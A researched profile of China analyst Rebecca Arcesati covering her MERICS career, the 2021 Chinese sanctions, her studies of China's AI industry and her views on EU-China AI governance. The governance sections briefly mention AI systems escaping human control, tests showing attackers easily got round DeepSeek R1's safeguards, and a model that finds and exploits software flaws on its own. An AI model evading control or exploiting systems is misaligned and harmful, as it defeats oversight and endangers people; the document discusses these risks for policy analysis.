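# Rebecca Arcesati: career, research on China's technology policy, and views on AI governance

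## Who is Rebecca Arcesati, and how did she come to co-lead technology research at MERICS?

Rebecca Arcesati is a China analyst who trained in Italy and Beijing. She is one of two heads of the Science, Technology and Innovation Program at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin, and works from its Brussels office. She took up the post in the spring of 2026, and older biographies give her previous title, Lead Analyst. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists her subjects as China's technology, innovation and digital policy, its AI and data strategies, innovation ties between Europe and China, and US-China technology competition.

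Arcesati's first publications at MERICS dealt with the cables, payment services and digital platforms that Chinese companies were building abroad. She later came to AI through work on data policy and technology competition.

### The institute and its money

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in 2013 to study contemporary China. The Schmidt family founded and endowed Stiftung Mercator, according to the foundation's annual report. The foundation remains the sole shareholder of MERICS and nominates one member of an advisory board made up of diplomats, academics, journalists and people from business and foundations. MERICS's *Governance* page lists the head of the Asia-Pacific division at the German Foreign Office among the board's members.

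MERICS's budget for 2024 was just under 4 million euros. Stiftung Mercator paid 52.6 percent of the year's funding, according to MERICS's *Transparency* page, and has promised 12 million euros for 2024 to 2028. In 2024 the German government also decided to give the institute 500,000 euros a year, about an eighth of the 2024 budget. France and Japan support its research under what MERICS calls a strategic partnership, and several ministries and the European Commission help fund particular projects. At the end of 2024 the institute also had 56 member organisations, 24 of them private. Members contributed about 240,000 euros in total in return for privileged access to its expertise.

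MERICS states that clients, partners and members have no influence on its strategic planning or findings. The members' fees are probably too small to buy much influence. Public money is the more interesting problem, since MERICS advises the German government, which helps fund it. The institute has been on the German lobby register since March 2022 and follows the register's code of conduct. None of this is a reason to doubt any particular piece of Arcesati's work, but readers of her advice to European governments should know that some of those governments also sponsor MERICS.

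### China's sanctions of March 2021

On 22 March 2021 the European Union imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where Beijing had interned large numbers of Uyghurs. China retaliated the same day with sanctions on ten individuals and four entities, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2021) accused of harming China's sovereignty and spreading "lies and disinformation". MERICS was one of the four entities, along with two EU bodies and a Danish foundation, the Alliance of Democracies. The ministry barred the individuals and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted companies and institutions associated with them from doing business with China.

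None of the ten worked at MERICS. In practice the entry ban kept MERICS staff out too, although read literally it covers only "the individuals concerned". According to Times Higher Education's *China steps up targeting of European academics* (2021), Beijing had banned dozens of researchers and their families; MERICS then had more than 30 analysts. Thorsten Benner, who directs the Global Public Policy Institute, another Berlin think tank, told the magazine that action against a whole research institute was "something entirely new". He thought Beijing wanted to frighten other China scholars into holding back criticism, and said a European conference had already withdrawn a sanctioned researcher's invitation to speak.

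MERICS (2021) rejected the accusations and said it would go on publishing fact-based analysis, partly to create openings for dialogue "even in difficult times". The heads of other research institutes protested in SWP's *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (2021), which described MERICS as the largest European think tank focused on China. Liu (2021) reported in *Scholars Rally to Defend Colleagues Sanctioned by Beijing* that hundreds of academics were signing a separate joint statement within about ten days.

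A former Chinese ambassador met MERICS representatives in November 2021, and they discussed easing the sanctions, several unnamed people told the *South China Morning Post*. Neither MERICS nor the Chinese embassy confirmed the meeting. The visit coincided with news that the EU would extend its own measures, according to Lo in *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'*, and the talks produced no result. Two years later, the institute's director, Mikko Huotari, still could not foresee when his staff would travel to China again, he said in Table.Media's *Mikko Huotari* (2023). Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) reported that Beijing dropped its sanctions on sitting members of the European Parliament in spring 2025 but drew criticism for keeping the restrictions on MERICS. Those restrictions were partially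 eased in July 2025, when Huotari was able to visit China.

Arcesati was already at MERICS when the sanctions came. If the ban applied to the whole staff, as the reporting and Huotari's remark indicate, she lost access to China early in her career and for at least four years. She turned to AI during those years. An analyst in that position can still read Chinese policy documents, follow companies' announcements and meet Chinese experts elsewhere, but cannot easily visit a laboratory in Beijing or learn through informal conversations there whether officials take a new plan seriously.

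### Education and first jobs

According to *Rebecca Arcesati*, a profile by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, she took a BA in Language Mediation and Cross-Cultural Communication at the University of Milan, then an MA in International Studies at the University of Turin, where she specialised in China's foreign policy and political economy. She also studied Chinese in Beijing and Dalian.

Her third degree is a Master of Laws (LL.M.) in China Studies from Peking University, though her concentration was politics and international relations. She was a Yenching Scholar at the Yenching Academy, which ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, describes as a master's programme hosted by Peking University. The programme was briefly in the news in September 2019 because the FBI had questioned at least five US citizens who had studied there. ChinaFile ran a discussion of why the FBI had questioned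 them, and lists it on Arcesati's contributor page.

Before joining MERICS, she worked on a project that helped Italian technology start-ups expand in China, and she was a research assistant in the China office of UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, according to her MERICS profile, *Rebecca Arcesati*. The start-up project was closer to her later work, since much of her early research concerned Chinese technology companies entering the European market.

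### From Junior Analyst to co-head

Arcesati joined MERICS in 2019 or earlier. The earliest dated record of her there is an article of 28 August 2019, written with two colleagues and listed among MERICS's *Belt and Road* publications. On 11 September 2019, ChinaFile described her as a Junior Analyst. She could have joined some months before the article came out.

By November 2021 she was an Analyst and was contributing to a policy paper for Institut Montaigne. By April 2024 she had been promoted to Lead Analyst, the title given on MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page. She still held it in October 2025, according to the notes to an episode on Chinese export controls, Geoeconomic Competition's *Deep Dive*, and in April 2026, according to MERICS's German-language staff list, *Expert:innen*.

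The change came within weeks of that. In May 2026 the institute listed Arcesati as "Head of Program (Co-lead)", and by June MERICS's *Experts* page gave Antonia Hmaidi the same title. Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, a head of programme in April, was listed in June as a Lead Analyst. Most likely, the two women took over the programme from him and he stayed on as a researcher, though the lists record only titles.

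MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page lists Hmaidi's fields as the geopolitics of technology, semiconductors, data science and hacking, and Arcesati's as technology, digital policy and artificial intelligence. Hmaidi focuses more on hardware, while Arcesati focuses more on policy and regulation. They had been writing together since at least July 2022, years before the appointment.

### From the Digital Silk Road to data policy

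*Networking the "Belt and Road"*, an August 2019 article by Thomas Eder, Arcesati and Jacob Mardell, is about the Digital Silk Road. This is the digital side of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending and construction abroad, which is best known for ports, railways and power stations. The article's subtitle, "The future is digital", states its thesis.

MERICS also compiled a database on the subject, apparently as part of the same project. According to a summary of the results by CCAS, an Indian research centre, Chinese entities had provided more than 17 billion US dollars for Digital Silk Road projects completed since 2013. At least 7 billion of this was loans and direct investment for fibre-optic cables and telecommunications networks, and more than 10 billion went into e-commerce and mobile payment deals. "Smart city" and "safe city" projects, which include urban surveillance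 systems, accounted for at least several hundred million. The researchers had too little information to estimate the amounts for data centres and research centres.

These figures are minimums and cover only finished projects. Most of the money went into shopping and payments. The surveillance projects that dominated Western debate were a small part of the total, though even a cheap camera network can matter a good deal to the people it films. The database's compilers saw several motives behind the spending, including Beijing's wish to turn Chinese companies into global champions and its ambition to lead in high technology.

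In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Arcesati wrote a comment on her own about the gap between Western worries and local demand. MERICS's *The Digital Silk Road is a development issue* starts from the digital divide. Remote work, online teaching and AI-assisted diagnosis were out of reach for most developing countries when they needed them. China was offering to help, and she gave the example of hospitals in Ecuador that were using an AI system developed by two Chinese companies to diagnose Covid-19. She wrote that Western observers talked mainly about espionage and surveillance, while the Chinese government talked about unmet needs for connectivity.

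If the argument is right, warnings about spying will not persuade a government that has no other offer. The argument explains reasonably well why Chinese technology sold. The Ecuador case is weaker evidence than it looks because it came from Chinese state media. It shows how Beijing wanted the world to see its companies, but gives little evidence of whether the system worked.

She then took on broader subjects, mostly with co-authors. In May 2020 she and four colleagues published a report on China's digital platform economy and its development towards "Industry 4.0", the use of networked digital systems in manufacturing. She also worked with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on *Common Code*, which set out a framework for an alliance of democracies on technology policy. CNAS's *Rebecca Arcesati* page lists five authors, with Martijn Rasser first, so the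 proposal was not hers alone. But it shows her moving from describing what Chinese companies did abroad towards considering how other countries should respond.

In June 2021 she returned to the subject of Chinese technology in developing countries with a study of Africa for ISPI, an Italian institute. Its subtitle, *From Building Infrastructure to Shaping Ecosystems*, marks a step beyond the 2019 article. Counts of cables and loans show who built a network, but whoever supplies the services and standards on top of it may have more influence. That same week, MERICS published its first long piece by her on AI, a report on AI ethics in China.

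In 2022 Arcesati wrote about China's data policy. On 4 July she published *China activates data in the national interest*, a comment on the state's effort to put the country's data to use. On 20 July she and Hmaidi wrote about a breach of a Shanghai police database, which in their view exposed lax data protection. Both pieces appear in MERICS's *Digital China* list. The breach was awkward for Beijing because getting more value from data requires gathering it and letting more people use it, and the police had failed to secure the data they already held.

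That December the same two authors explained in *The Diplomat*, a magazine on Asian affairs, why Europe was struggling with US export controls on China. In her next comment on data, in February 2023, Arcesati argued that Europe needed a strategy "to live with China" as data rules diverged. In August she wrote about how Chinese censors had softened their draft rules for generative AI, and in November MERICS published the report on European-Chinese AI collaboration that she wrote with Wendy Chang, Hmaidi and Kai von Carnap.

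## What has her research found about China's AI industry and its ties to Europe?

In her research on Chinese AI, Arcesati mostly studies what the industry still needs from abroad and what Europe gives and gets in dealing with it. She wrote nearly all the longer reports with colleagues. Wendy Chang and Arcesati's co-head, Antonia Hmaidi, each co-wrote three of them. Chang's own comments cover AI policy and the chip trade. Altynay Junusova co-wrote two reports in 2026 and has written separately about the robot maker UBTech. Chang or Junusova is listed first on the three big joint reports of 2025 and 2026, so Arcesati was probably not the lead author, and outsiders cannot tell who wrote which part.

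### Joint papers, and how to find the risky ones

In *AI Entanglements* (2023), Arcesati, Chang and colleagues examined how closely European and Chinese AI research had become linked. The German Foreign Office funded the study. The four analysts searched the full text of papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers, for a long list of AI terms. They adapted much of the list from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. They kept papers from 2017 to 2022 that OpenAlex had also tagged as artificial intelligence and that had at least one author at a Chinese institution and one in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland. They excluded papers with more than 20 authors, which left 36,951.

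British institutions contributed to 17,266 of them, or 47 percent. Germany came next with 4,472. Between 2017 and 2021, the share of Europe's AI papers with a Chinese co-author rose from about 5 to about 10 percent, and Britain's rose from 11 to 21 percent. The share of China's AI papers with a European co-author rose only from 6 to 8 percent. Even that overstates China's reliance on Europe, because the search covered only papers in English, and about four fifths of Chinese AI papers appear only in Chinese, mostly without foreign partners. The analysts thought Britain might be becoming dependent on Chinese researchers.

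About half of the papers disclosed their funding, and four fifths of those had Chinese funding. Joint papers were also cited more often than European papers in general. So by 2022, the common view that China takes knowledge out of Europe was at best half right.

Picking out the papers that might help China's army or police was harder. The analysts drew up a list of Chinese institutions with military or police ties, mainly from a tracker of defence universities run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Then they looked for papers that had a co-author from one of these institutions and contained words linked to a sensitive use, such as "target tracking" or "emotion recognition".

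Some of the collaborations they found are hard to defend. *AI entanglements*, the web edition of the MERICS report, describes a 2022 paper by a researcher at the German military's university in Munich and colleagues at a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The paper used machine learning to extract data from remote-sensing images, which automated targeting also requires. A researcher at the University of Huddersfield worked with a university in Xi'an on spotting "abnormalities" in people's behaviour on surveillance video. The Xi'an university runs joint laboratories with the Ministry of Public Security, which controls the police. The annex also lists a 2017 paper on missile guidance from Cranfield University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, and a 2021 paper on monitoring negative mental states, co-written by researchers at the University of Lincoln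 and the ministry.

The totals are less reliable than the individual cases. The analysts counted 16,386 papers with a co-author from an institution that the Chinese military controls or has close ties to. They called this "roughly half" of the set, though it is 44 percent. The list of risky institutions in the annex includes military academies, but also Peking University, where Arcesati took her LL.M., and other large civilian universities that come under the state agency for defence science. It omits Tsinghua University, although the analysts write that Tsinghua does important military AI research. If the count covers the whole list, as the wording suggests, it reflects how Beijing organises its universities more than how many Europeans have helped with weapons. The analysts acknowledge that the links do not all carry the same risk.

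The keywords are also too broad. The AI terms include "parameter", "algorithm" and "cascade", which appear in almost any kind of technical writing, so the selection must have relied mostly on OpenAlex's own tag. By OpenAlex's labels, the largest subject in the final set is quantum mechanics, with 10,329 papers, ahead of machine learning with 9,278. Quantum mechanics is unlikely to be what European and Chinese AI researchers mostly work on together. The examples of work that could aid Chinese information operations include a paper on transferring fashion styles between pictures of people and another on classifying fake news. A propagandist might find a use for either, but also for a great deal of other research on images and text.

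The analysts also assigned each company laboratory to the country of its headquarters, so a paper by Huawei's staff in Germany and a German university counts as Chinese-European even if all the authors work in the same city. The tables list two American universities, Clemson and Fairfield, as British.

The analysis can also miss military links because OpenAlex seldom identifies the laboratory within a university. Shenzhen University, for example, has 581 papers in the set and hosts a defence laboratory for automatic target recognition, but the analysts could not tell whether any of the co-authors worked there. They left out patents and Chinese-language papers. They also kept surveillance companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek off the risk list, though they wrote that any links with them need further investigation. They contacted about 40 practitioners and other experts, but only eight agreed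 to an interview. One of the eight, an export control officer, said that scientists at the officer's university routinely did "clearly dual-use" AI research with Chinese partners linked to the military.

Investment linked the two sides much less than research did. The analysts used Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, and found investors from China or Hong Kong in 98 of 8,037 deals for European AI companies, or 1.2 percent. European investors took part in 81 of 2,165 Chinese deals, or 3.7 percent. Those 81 deals raised 11.2 billion euros, while the 98 European deals raised 1.4 billion. Both sums are for whole funding rounds, and the database does not show how much each investor put in. It also misses Chinese money invested through funds based elsewhere.

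The history of LIAMA, a joint laboratory, shows how the relationship changed. The French computing institute INRIA and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation founded it in 1997, when Chinese computer science needed help. The Chinese institute has since become a world-class AI centre with extensive police partnerships. LIAMA last reported activity in 2019.

### China's response to decoupling

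By 2024, how China would cope if it lost its foreign ties had become the more pressing question. *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization* (Arcesati, 2024) is a brief she wrote alone for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. It describes three responses to US export controls and to "decoupling", the unwinding of technology links between the US and China.

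The first is to make better use of scarce chips. Since 2021 the Chinese government has been building a national network of computing centres, partly in western provinces where land and electricity are cheap. Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, lead one part of it, a grid that combines different kinds of chips and distributes computing power like a public utility. Arcesati thought this side of Chinese policy deserved more attention than it got. She also warned that poor coordination between regions and agencies could lead to fragmented and wasteful investment.

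China's second response is what officials call the "whole-of-nation" approach, in which the state brings laboratories and leading companies together to build large models. In July 2023 it picked six companies, including Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba, to develop national standards for language models. Beijing's city government expected capable firms to share computing power with smaller ones. Arcesati doubted that competitors would share it, and saw a tension between state steering and market-led innovation.

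Third, she expected Chinese companies and laboratories to look for partners outside the United States, above all in Europe. The evidence for this is weaker. She relied on figures from *AI Entanglements*, which stop in 2022, and the major US chip controls only came in October of that year, so the growth in joint papers between 2017 and 2022 cannot be a response to them. She called it only "plausible" that China would turn to other partners.

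### Chips, frameworks and language models

*China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025) examines each layer of China's AI industry to see where the country could manage without foreign technology. It draws on policy documents, company material, press reports and public benchmarks. The German research ministry funded the research, completed in June 2025.

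Chips are the bottom layer, and the research found that China still relied on foreign ones. The state gives this layer its heaviest support, with the three rounds of its main semiconductor fund totalling 683 billion yuan. Chinese companies can design good AI chips, but they struggle to make them. Only one Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, could produce chips at 7 nanometres, an advanced process though not the world's best, and Huawei had up to 70 percent of its capacity. China could not yet make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Huawei's newest chip, the 910C, was two of its older chips packaged together.

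Software added to the problem. Developers had written most AI models for CUDA, the programming platform of the American chip designer Nvidia, and Huawei's substitute often crashed. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou startup whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, considered the 910C inadequate for training.

Chang and colleagues wrote that Nvidia sold more than a million of its H20 chips in China in 2024, while Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips. The news story they cite dates from May 2024, so it cannot include final sales for that year. Nvidia probably still outsold Huawei, given how wide the gap is.

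Machine-learning frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build and train models, are in the middle. China has its own, chiefly Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore, but its developers prefer PyTorch and TensorFlow, which American companies created. In April 2025 the analysts searched Gitee, the Chinese code-sharing site where Huawei develops MindSpore, and got 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 for each of the American frameworks. This is a crude measure, but if anything the site should favour Huawei. The analysts thought it unlikely that Washington could cut China off from the American frameworks, because both are open source with permissive licences, so this dependence is much less dangerous than the one on chips.

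Language models are at the top, and the analysts judged China to be "quite self-sufficient" in them. In March 2025, five of the 20 best models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by volunteers' blind votes, were Chinese, and DeepSeek-R1 came sixth. "Self-sufficient" is a generous term, since several Chinese developers had built on the architecture of Meta's open LLaMA models and most still depended on Nvidia chips.

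Serving a good model to many users was also harder than building one. In February 2025, SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, tested 18 platforms that offered DeepSeek-R1. Two American hosts did best in the test, which found slow responses and many incomplete or missing answers.

DeepSeek's success fits the doubts Arcesati expressed in 2024 about China's whole-of-nation approach. A hedge fund backed the company, which succeeded with little help from the state. Meanwhile, up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources sat unused, the kind of waste she had warned about.

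### How the 2025 verdicts have held

The verdict on chips has held up well. In March 2026 MERICS published Chang's comment *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. The H200 is a considerably stronger Nvidia chip than the H20. Beijing would have little reason to let foreign chips in if China had enough good ones of its own. Three months later, *China launches $295 billion drive to boost AI self-reliance* (Çıtak, 2026) reported on a new five-year programme. Beijing presumably would not plan to spend that much on self-reliance if it thought China had already achieved it.

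The 2025 report was wrong about the supply of American chips. Washington had just restricted the H20, and the analysts expected this to make things harder for Chinese AI companies, although they called the future of the controls "far from certain". Within a year, China was receiving a better American chip.

The verdict on language models still holds at the end of 2026. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American ones. The forecast that fewer Chinese companies would build large models has been less accurate. The analysts noted that 01.AI had stopped training new models, Baichuan had moved into medicine, and Moonshot, the startup behind the Kimi models, was also exploring specialised applications. But Moonshot has kept developing large models, including Kimi K3, so the chip shortage has not forced every startup to stop.

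MERICS's *Orbital geopolitics*, which Junusova wrote with Arcesati and Hmaidi in February 2026, describes a similar gap between China's plans and its means. Two state-led projects plan to put 27,992 internet satellites into low orbit and had launched about 260. To keep their full rights to radio spectrum, they need a tenth of the total in orbit by the end of 2026, which the analysts called impossible. China has no reusable rocket, and its launches cost seven or eight times as much per kilogram as those of the American company SpaceX.

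### Robots, and what is hype

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, is the first since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment from just before the plan's adoption, Arcesati expected the planners to bet heavily on robots and humanoids, among other systems. She warned that going all in on AI did not guarantee success. She summed up the plan in her subtitle as "self-reliance, diffusion, and a lot of hype", where diffusion means getting AI into use throughout the economy.

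Two months later, Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026) examined the robot part of that bet in *Embodied AI*. China already has an industrial base for it. Over the last five years, Chinese factories installed more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and in 2024 Chinese suppliers won more than half of their home market for the first time. Electric car makers can also reuse their batteries, cameras and sensors in robots, which keeps costs down.

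Most of these machines are fixed in place and do a single job. Humanoid robots get the attention but are a tiny part of the industry. China made 12,800 of them in 2025, about 90 percent of the world's total. The analysts put China's industrial robot output at 556,000 a year in the text and at 773,074 for 2025 in a chart. The lower figure comes from an August 2025 newspaper article, so it is probably the total for 2024. Humanoid output is about 2 percent of either figure.

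The hype centers on videos of dancing and kickboxing robots. In most of them, the robot follows a programmed routine or a person controls it remotely. In factories, humanoids carry loads, sort parts and do simple inspections, usually in small trials. The founder of UBTech says they are "only half as efficient as humans".

They are also too expensive. A Chinese industrial humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. The securities firm Guotai estimates that one would pay for itself at 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's wages at 80,000 a year. This seems to assume the robot replaces a whole worker. If it does half the work, the break-even price falls to 80,000 yuan, unless the factory runs it for a second shift. So the analysts' estimate that costs must fall by at least half may be too optimistic.

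As with chips, the robots' software is largely foreign. *Embodied AI*, the web edition of the MERICS report, says that most major Chinese robot companies work with Nvidia's products in some way, and that five were among the first to receive its latest robot computer. US export controls have not focused on this type of chip, but the analysts think that could change as the chips become more powerful, which would leave the Chinese companies exposed.

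Around 150 Chinese companies make humanoids, and many are losing money in a price war. Officials have started to warn of overcapacity. The analysts also worry about jobs, citing estimates that robots could replace at least 70 percent of China's manufacturing jobs, in a country with nearly 300 million migrant workers and a weak safety net. If humanoids are as clumsy and overpriced as the research found, they are not an urgent threat to jobs now, but they could cause mass displacement later, and ordinary industrial robots are already in use.

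The analysts still think China could come to dominate the market. They compare humanoids with electric cars, which state-backed Chinese companies first learned to build cheaply before catching up on quality. This is a fair warning to European manufacturers, but the comparison is imperfect because even a poor electric car could do a car's job from the start, and buyers already knew what they wanted it for. Humanoid makers still have to show that their robots can do a factory job well enough to be worth the price.

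## What does she say about AI risk and how to govern it?

Arcesati has written about the problems of governing AI since at least 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. That year MERICS published her report on AI ethics in China, *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Incentives*, in which she saw a gap between the ethical principles circulating there and the incentives of the people meant to follow them. Her recent work is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and includes the possibility that people could lose control of it. She gives no odds of a catastrophe, but she accepts scientists' judgment that the risk is serious and asks what rival governments could still do about it together.

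### Rivalry as a security dilemma

She discusses AI risk and governance most fully in a paper she wrote alone in December 2025 for an EU-funded exchange between European and Chinese think tanks. In it she compares the AI race to a "security dilemma", an idea she takes from a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. In such a dilemma, a state that arms to protect itself makes its rivals feel less safe, so they arm too, and everyone ends up in more danger even if nobody wanted a fight.

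According to Arcesati, the United States and China each want better AI than the other, above all for their armed forces, and neither will hold back without an assurance that the other will too. Each may also misread what the other is building. Prominent people in the American AI industry have told Washington that regulation would help China. Arcesati thinks Western analysts pay too little attention to how people in China interpret such claims and American efforts to build artificial general intelligence. She fears that dangerous capabilities will spread without proper safeguards.

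The comparison explains why scientists' warnings have had so little effect on governments, but it leaves out commercial competition. AI companies in the United States and China also race against domestic rivals, and would continue to even if the two governments trusted each other completely.

Arcesati expects little from talks about most kinds of misuse. Hackers based in China have tried to exploit Google's Gemini models, and several EU countries have blamed the Chinese government for cyberattacks, so the two sides can do little more than share their concerns about hacking. She says the same of AI-made propaganda. She makes an exception for talks about keeping nuclear and biological weapons from non-state actors, which even rivals have reason to do.

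That judgement has held up well, as the two governments have chosen roughly the subject she expected, though they have produced little so far. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would work out best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get ahold of these models", according to one contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026). In November Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The AI safety blogger jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that China's own record of the meeting adds little detail.

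She also discusses existing harms. In China, biometric surveillance has accompanied grave human rights abuses. But Chinese regulators have tried to stop platforms from misusing algorithms to schedule gig workers' shifts. People in both China and Europe worry about losing jobs to AI. She thinks Beijing has become more tolerant of such risks since DeepSeek's success, because it wants AI used throughout the economy and faces pressure from American competition.

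### DeepSeek R1 and the European threshold

Her main example of a gap in European law is DeepSeek's R1 model. She cites tests by Holistic AI and Qualys, two companies that sell such testing, which found that R1 handled sensitive data insecurely and that attackers could easily get round its safeguards. Qualys reported that R1 failed more than half of its tests.

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must test their models against attack, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Arcesati points out that R1 fell below the threshold. She attributes this to the model's "size", but the threshold is based on the number of operations used in training.

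A common rule of thumb makes it possible to check her claim. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text, that the model learns from. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model called V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

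This is a third of the threshold. R1 needed further training, but that would have had to use twice as much computing as the base model to bring the total to 10^25, and DeepSeek reported using far less.

Arcesati is right that R1 falls well below the Act's threshold. It does so because its design uses only some of its parameters on each token. A model of the same size that used all of them would have needed about 6 × 10^25 operations for the same text, six times the threshold. The threshold measures how much computing a developer used, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Chinese companies that are short of chips have a particularly strong reason to find methods that need less computing, and the better they get at it, the fewer of their models the threshold will cover.

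The example is less useful as evidence of danger, because weak safeguards matter most when a model could do something terrible without them, and Arcesati does not show that R1 could. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and Arcesati acknowledges that the Act has some flexibility. The duties for general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so R1 exposed a weakness in the law's design but could not show how well regulators would enforce the law.

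### Does anyone have the tools for misalignment?

Arcesati also claims that neither the EU nor China has the governance tools to deal with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful or unintended outcomes and might escape human control. She writes that European law concentrates on applications and on enforcement after the fact. Chinese scientists research alignment, but Beijing has not turned their work into binding standards.

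This claim is too strong for Europe. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks of the models themselves, and the accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among those risks. The code is voluntary, though, and leaves much of the assessment to the developers. Arcesati argues more convincingly that the European AI Office, which supervises these models, had neither the money nor the staff to do what Britain's AI Security Institute does. In late 2025 Europe had some formal tools, but probably nobody in Brussels could tell whether an advanced model was misaligned.

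In 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to keep AI safe, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping spoke to the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, about AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. Arcesati takes this as a sign that the party may be looking beyond censorship, its first concern with AI, to a wider set of risks.

Her other evidence is a non-binding standard from September 2025. The risks it lists include unemployment and "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to missiles and weapons of mass destruction. That phrase refers to the spread of knowledge about weapons, but a reader who searches Chinese documents for "loss of control" can easily confuse it with the risk of an AI system that resists being switched off.

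### Narrow talks with political backing

Arcesati considers a major AI agreement between the EU and China out of reach. She instead recommends that scientists and other experts hold talks on a few carefully chosen subjects, with open support from politicians.

There are several obstacles to cooperation between EU and Chinese regulators. The EU protects personal data as an individual right, but Arcesati finds no equivalent in Chinese law, and Beijing gives priority to controlling information. The EU passed one broad AI law, while China regulates one type of technology at a time and relies heavily on technical standards. Arcesati thinks regulators could still share what they have learned about particular problems.

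She also writes that European misconceptions about digital surveillance in China helped bring about the EU's ban on AI-driven "social scoring". She supports rejecting practices that endanger human rights, but believes that officials who knew little about China then let their objections to such practices get in the way of almost any contact, even on subjects where the two sides might agree.

The most serious obstacle to cooperation on safety is that it can be dangerous. Testing a model for dangerous abilities means learning how to bring them out. If European and Chinese institutes did this together, one side could acquire dual-use (civilian and military) technology or learn where the other's systems are vulnerable. Arcesati says Europe would not want such know-how to reach the Chinese military. Cooperation is also harder because the Beijing Academy of AI, an obvious partner, is on a US trade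 blacklist.

Yet her list of low-risk subjects includes "frameworks for model testing and evaluation". The two positions are compatible if the experts discuss how to design and report a test without running one together or sharing the results. That limit will be hard to keep, because a discussion of method that leaves out every revealing detail may not be much use. Her other suggestions are easier to keep safe: agreements on emergency preparedness, funding for research on safety and verification, and discussions of non-proliferation and of how to assess risks.

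Experts already hold such talks in Track 2 dialogues, which are informal meetings between influential people who are not government officials. Arcesati names two examples, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants declared in Venice in 2024 that AI safety is a global public good, and a dialogue between Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. British institutions have led much of this work, and she wants the EU to do more of it.

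She says herself, though, that such talks rarely influence policy. She wants them to have political backing, without which she thinks they will stay constrained. That could help in Europe, where contact with China on AI is often close to taboo. It is less clear that it would help in China, where the government already strictly controls scientific exchanges. Chinese participants may need government approval to speak at all, in which case what they say will be partly diplomacy. The EU and China also cannot end a race that is mainly between China and the United States. The best argument for her proposal is that it would take little to implement and would give Europeans some idea of whom to call in an emergency.

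### Mythos and the summer of 2026

Such contacts became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it considered the cybersecurity risk too great. MERICS lists the June ChinaFile discussion about AI governance among Arcesati's publications. One of the six contributions, on the reaction to Mythos in China, may well be hers, since it combines her usual subjects with a European angle, but this is a guess.

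Arcesati draws three "truths" from the Mythos affair. The first is that very few firms hold both the strongest models and the knowledge of how to secure them. Chinese officials asked for access to Mythos and did not get it, and even the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait until June for an invitation. The second is that AI that finds and exploits software flaws by itself makes everyone less secure. Chinese security companies admit that they have no comparable AI and are trying to build it. The third is that the danger should push Washington and Beijing towards at least some common ground.

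The second of these makes the third harder to achieve. A model that finds flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, so China's effort to catch up will look threatening even if Beijing only wants to protect its own networks. This is a particularly clear example of the security dilemma described in the December paper, regardless of who wrote the comment.

### What did Xi mean by "loss of control"?

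On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance there in person. He announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body China had proposed a year before, now existed. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, and an AI-powered weather warning system for 30 countries.

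Most of Xi's (2026) speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, was about growth and cooperation. But he also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control" and, near the end, for better measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控).

Arcesati analysed the speech a few days later in the DigiChina forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. She explains that Chinese policy documents have long required AI to be "controllable" (可控), a term that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" is more specific, and she reads it as the risk of AI systems going wrong. Xi had raised this danger in January, in a closed Politburo session on future technologies in general. The Shanghai speech was public, and it was the first time he was known to have raised the danger about AI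 in particular.

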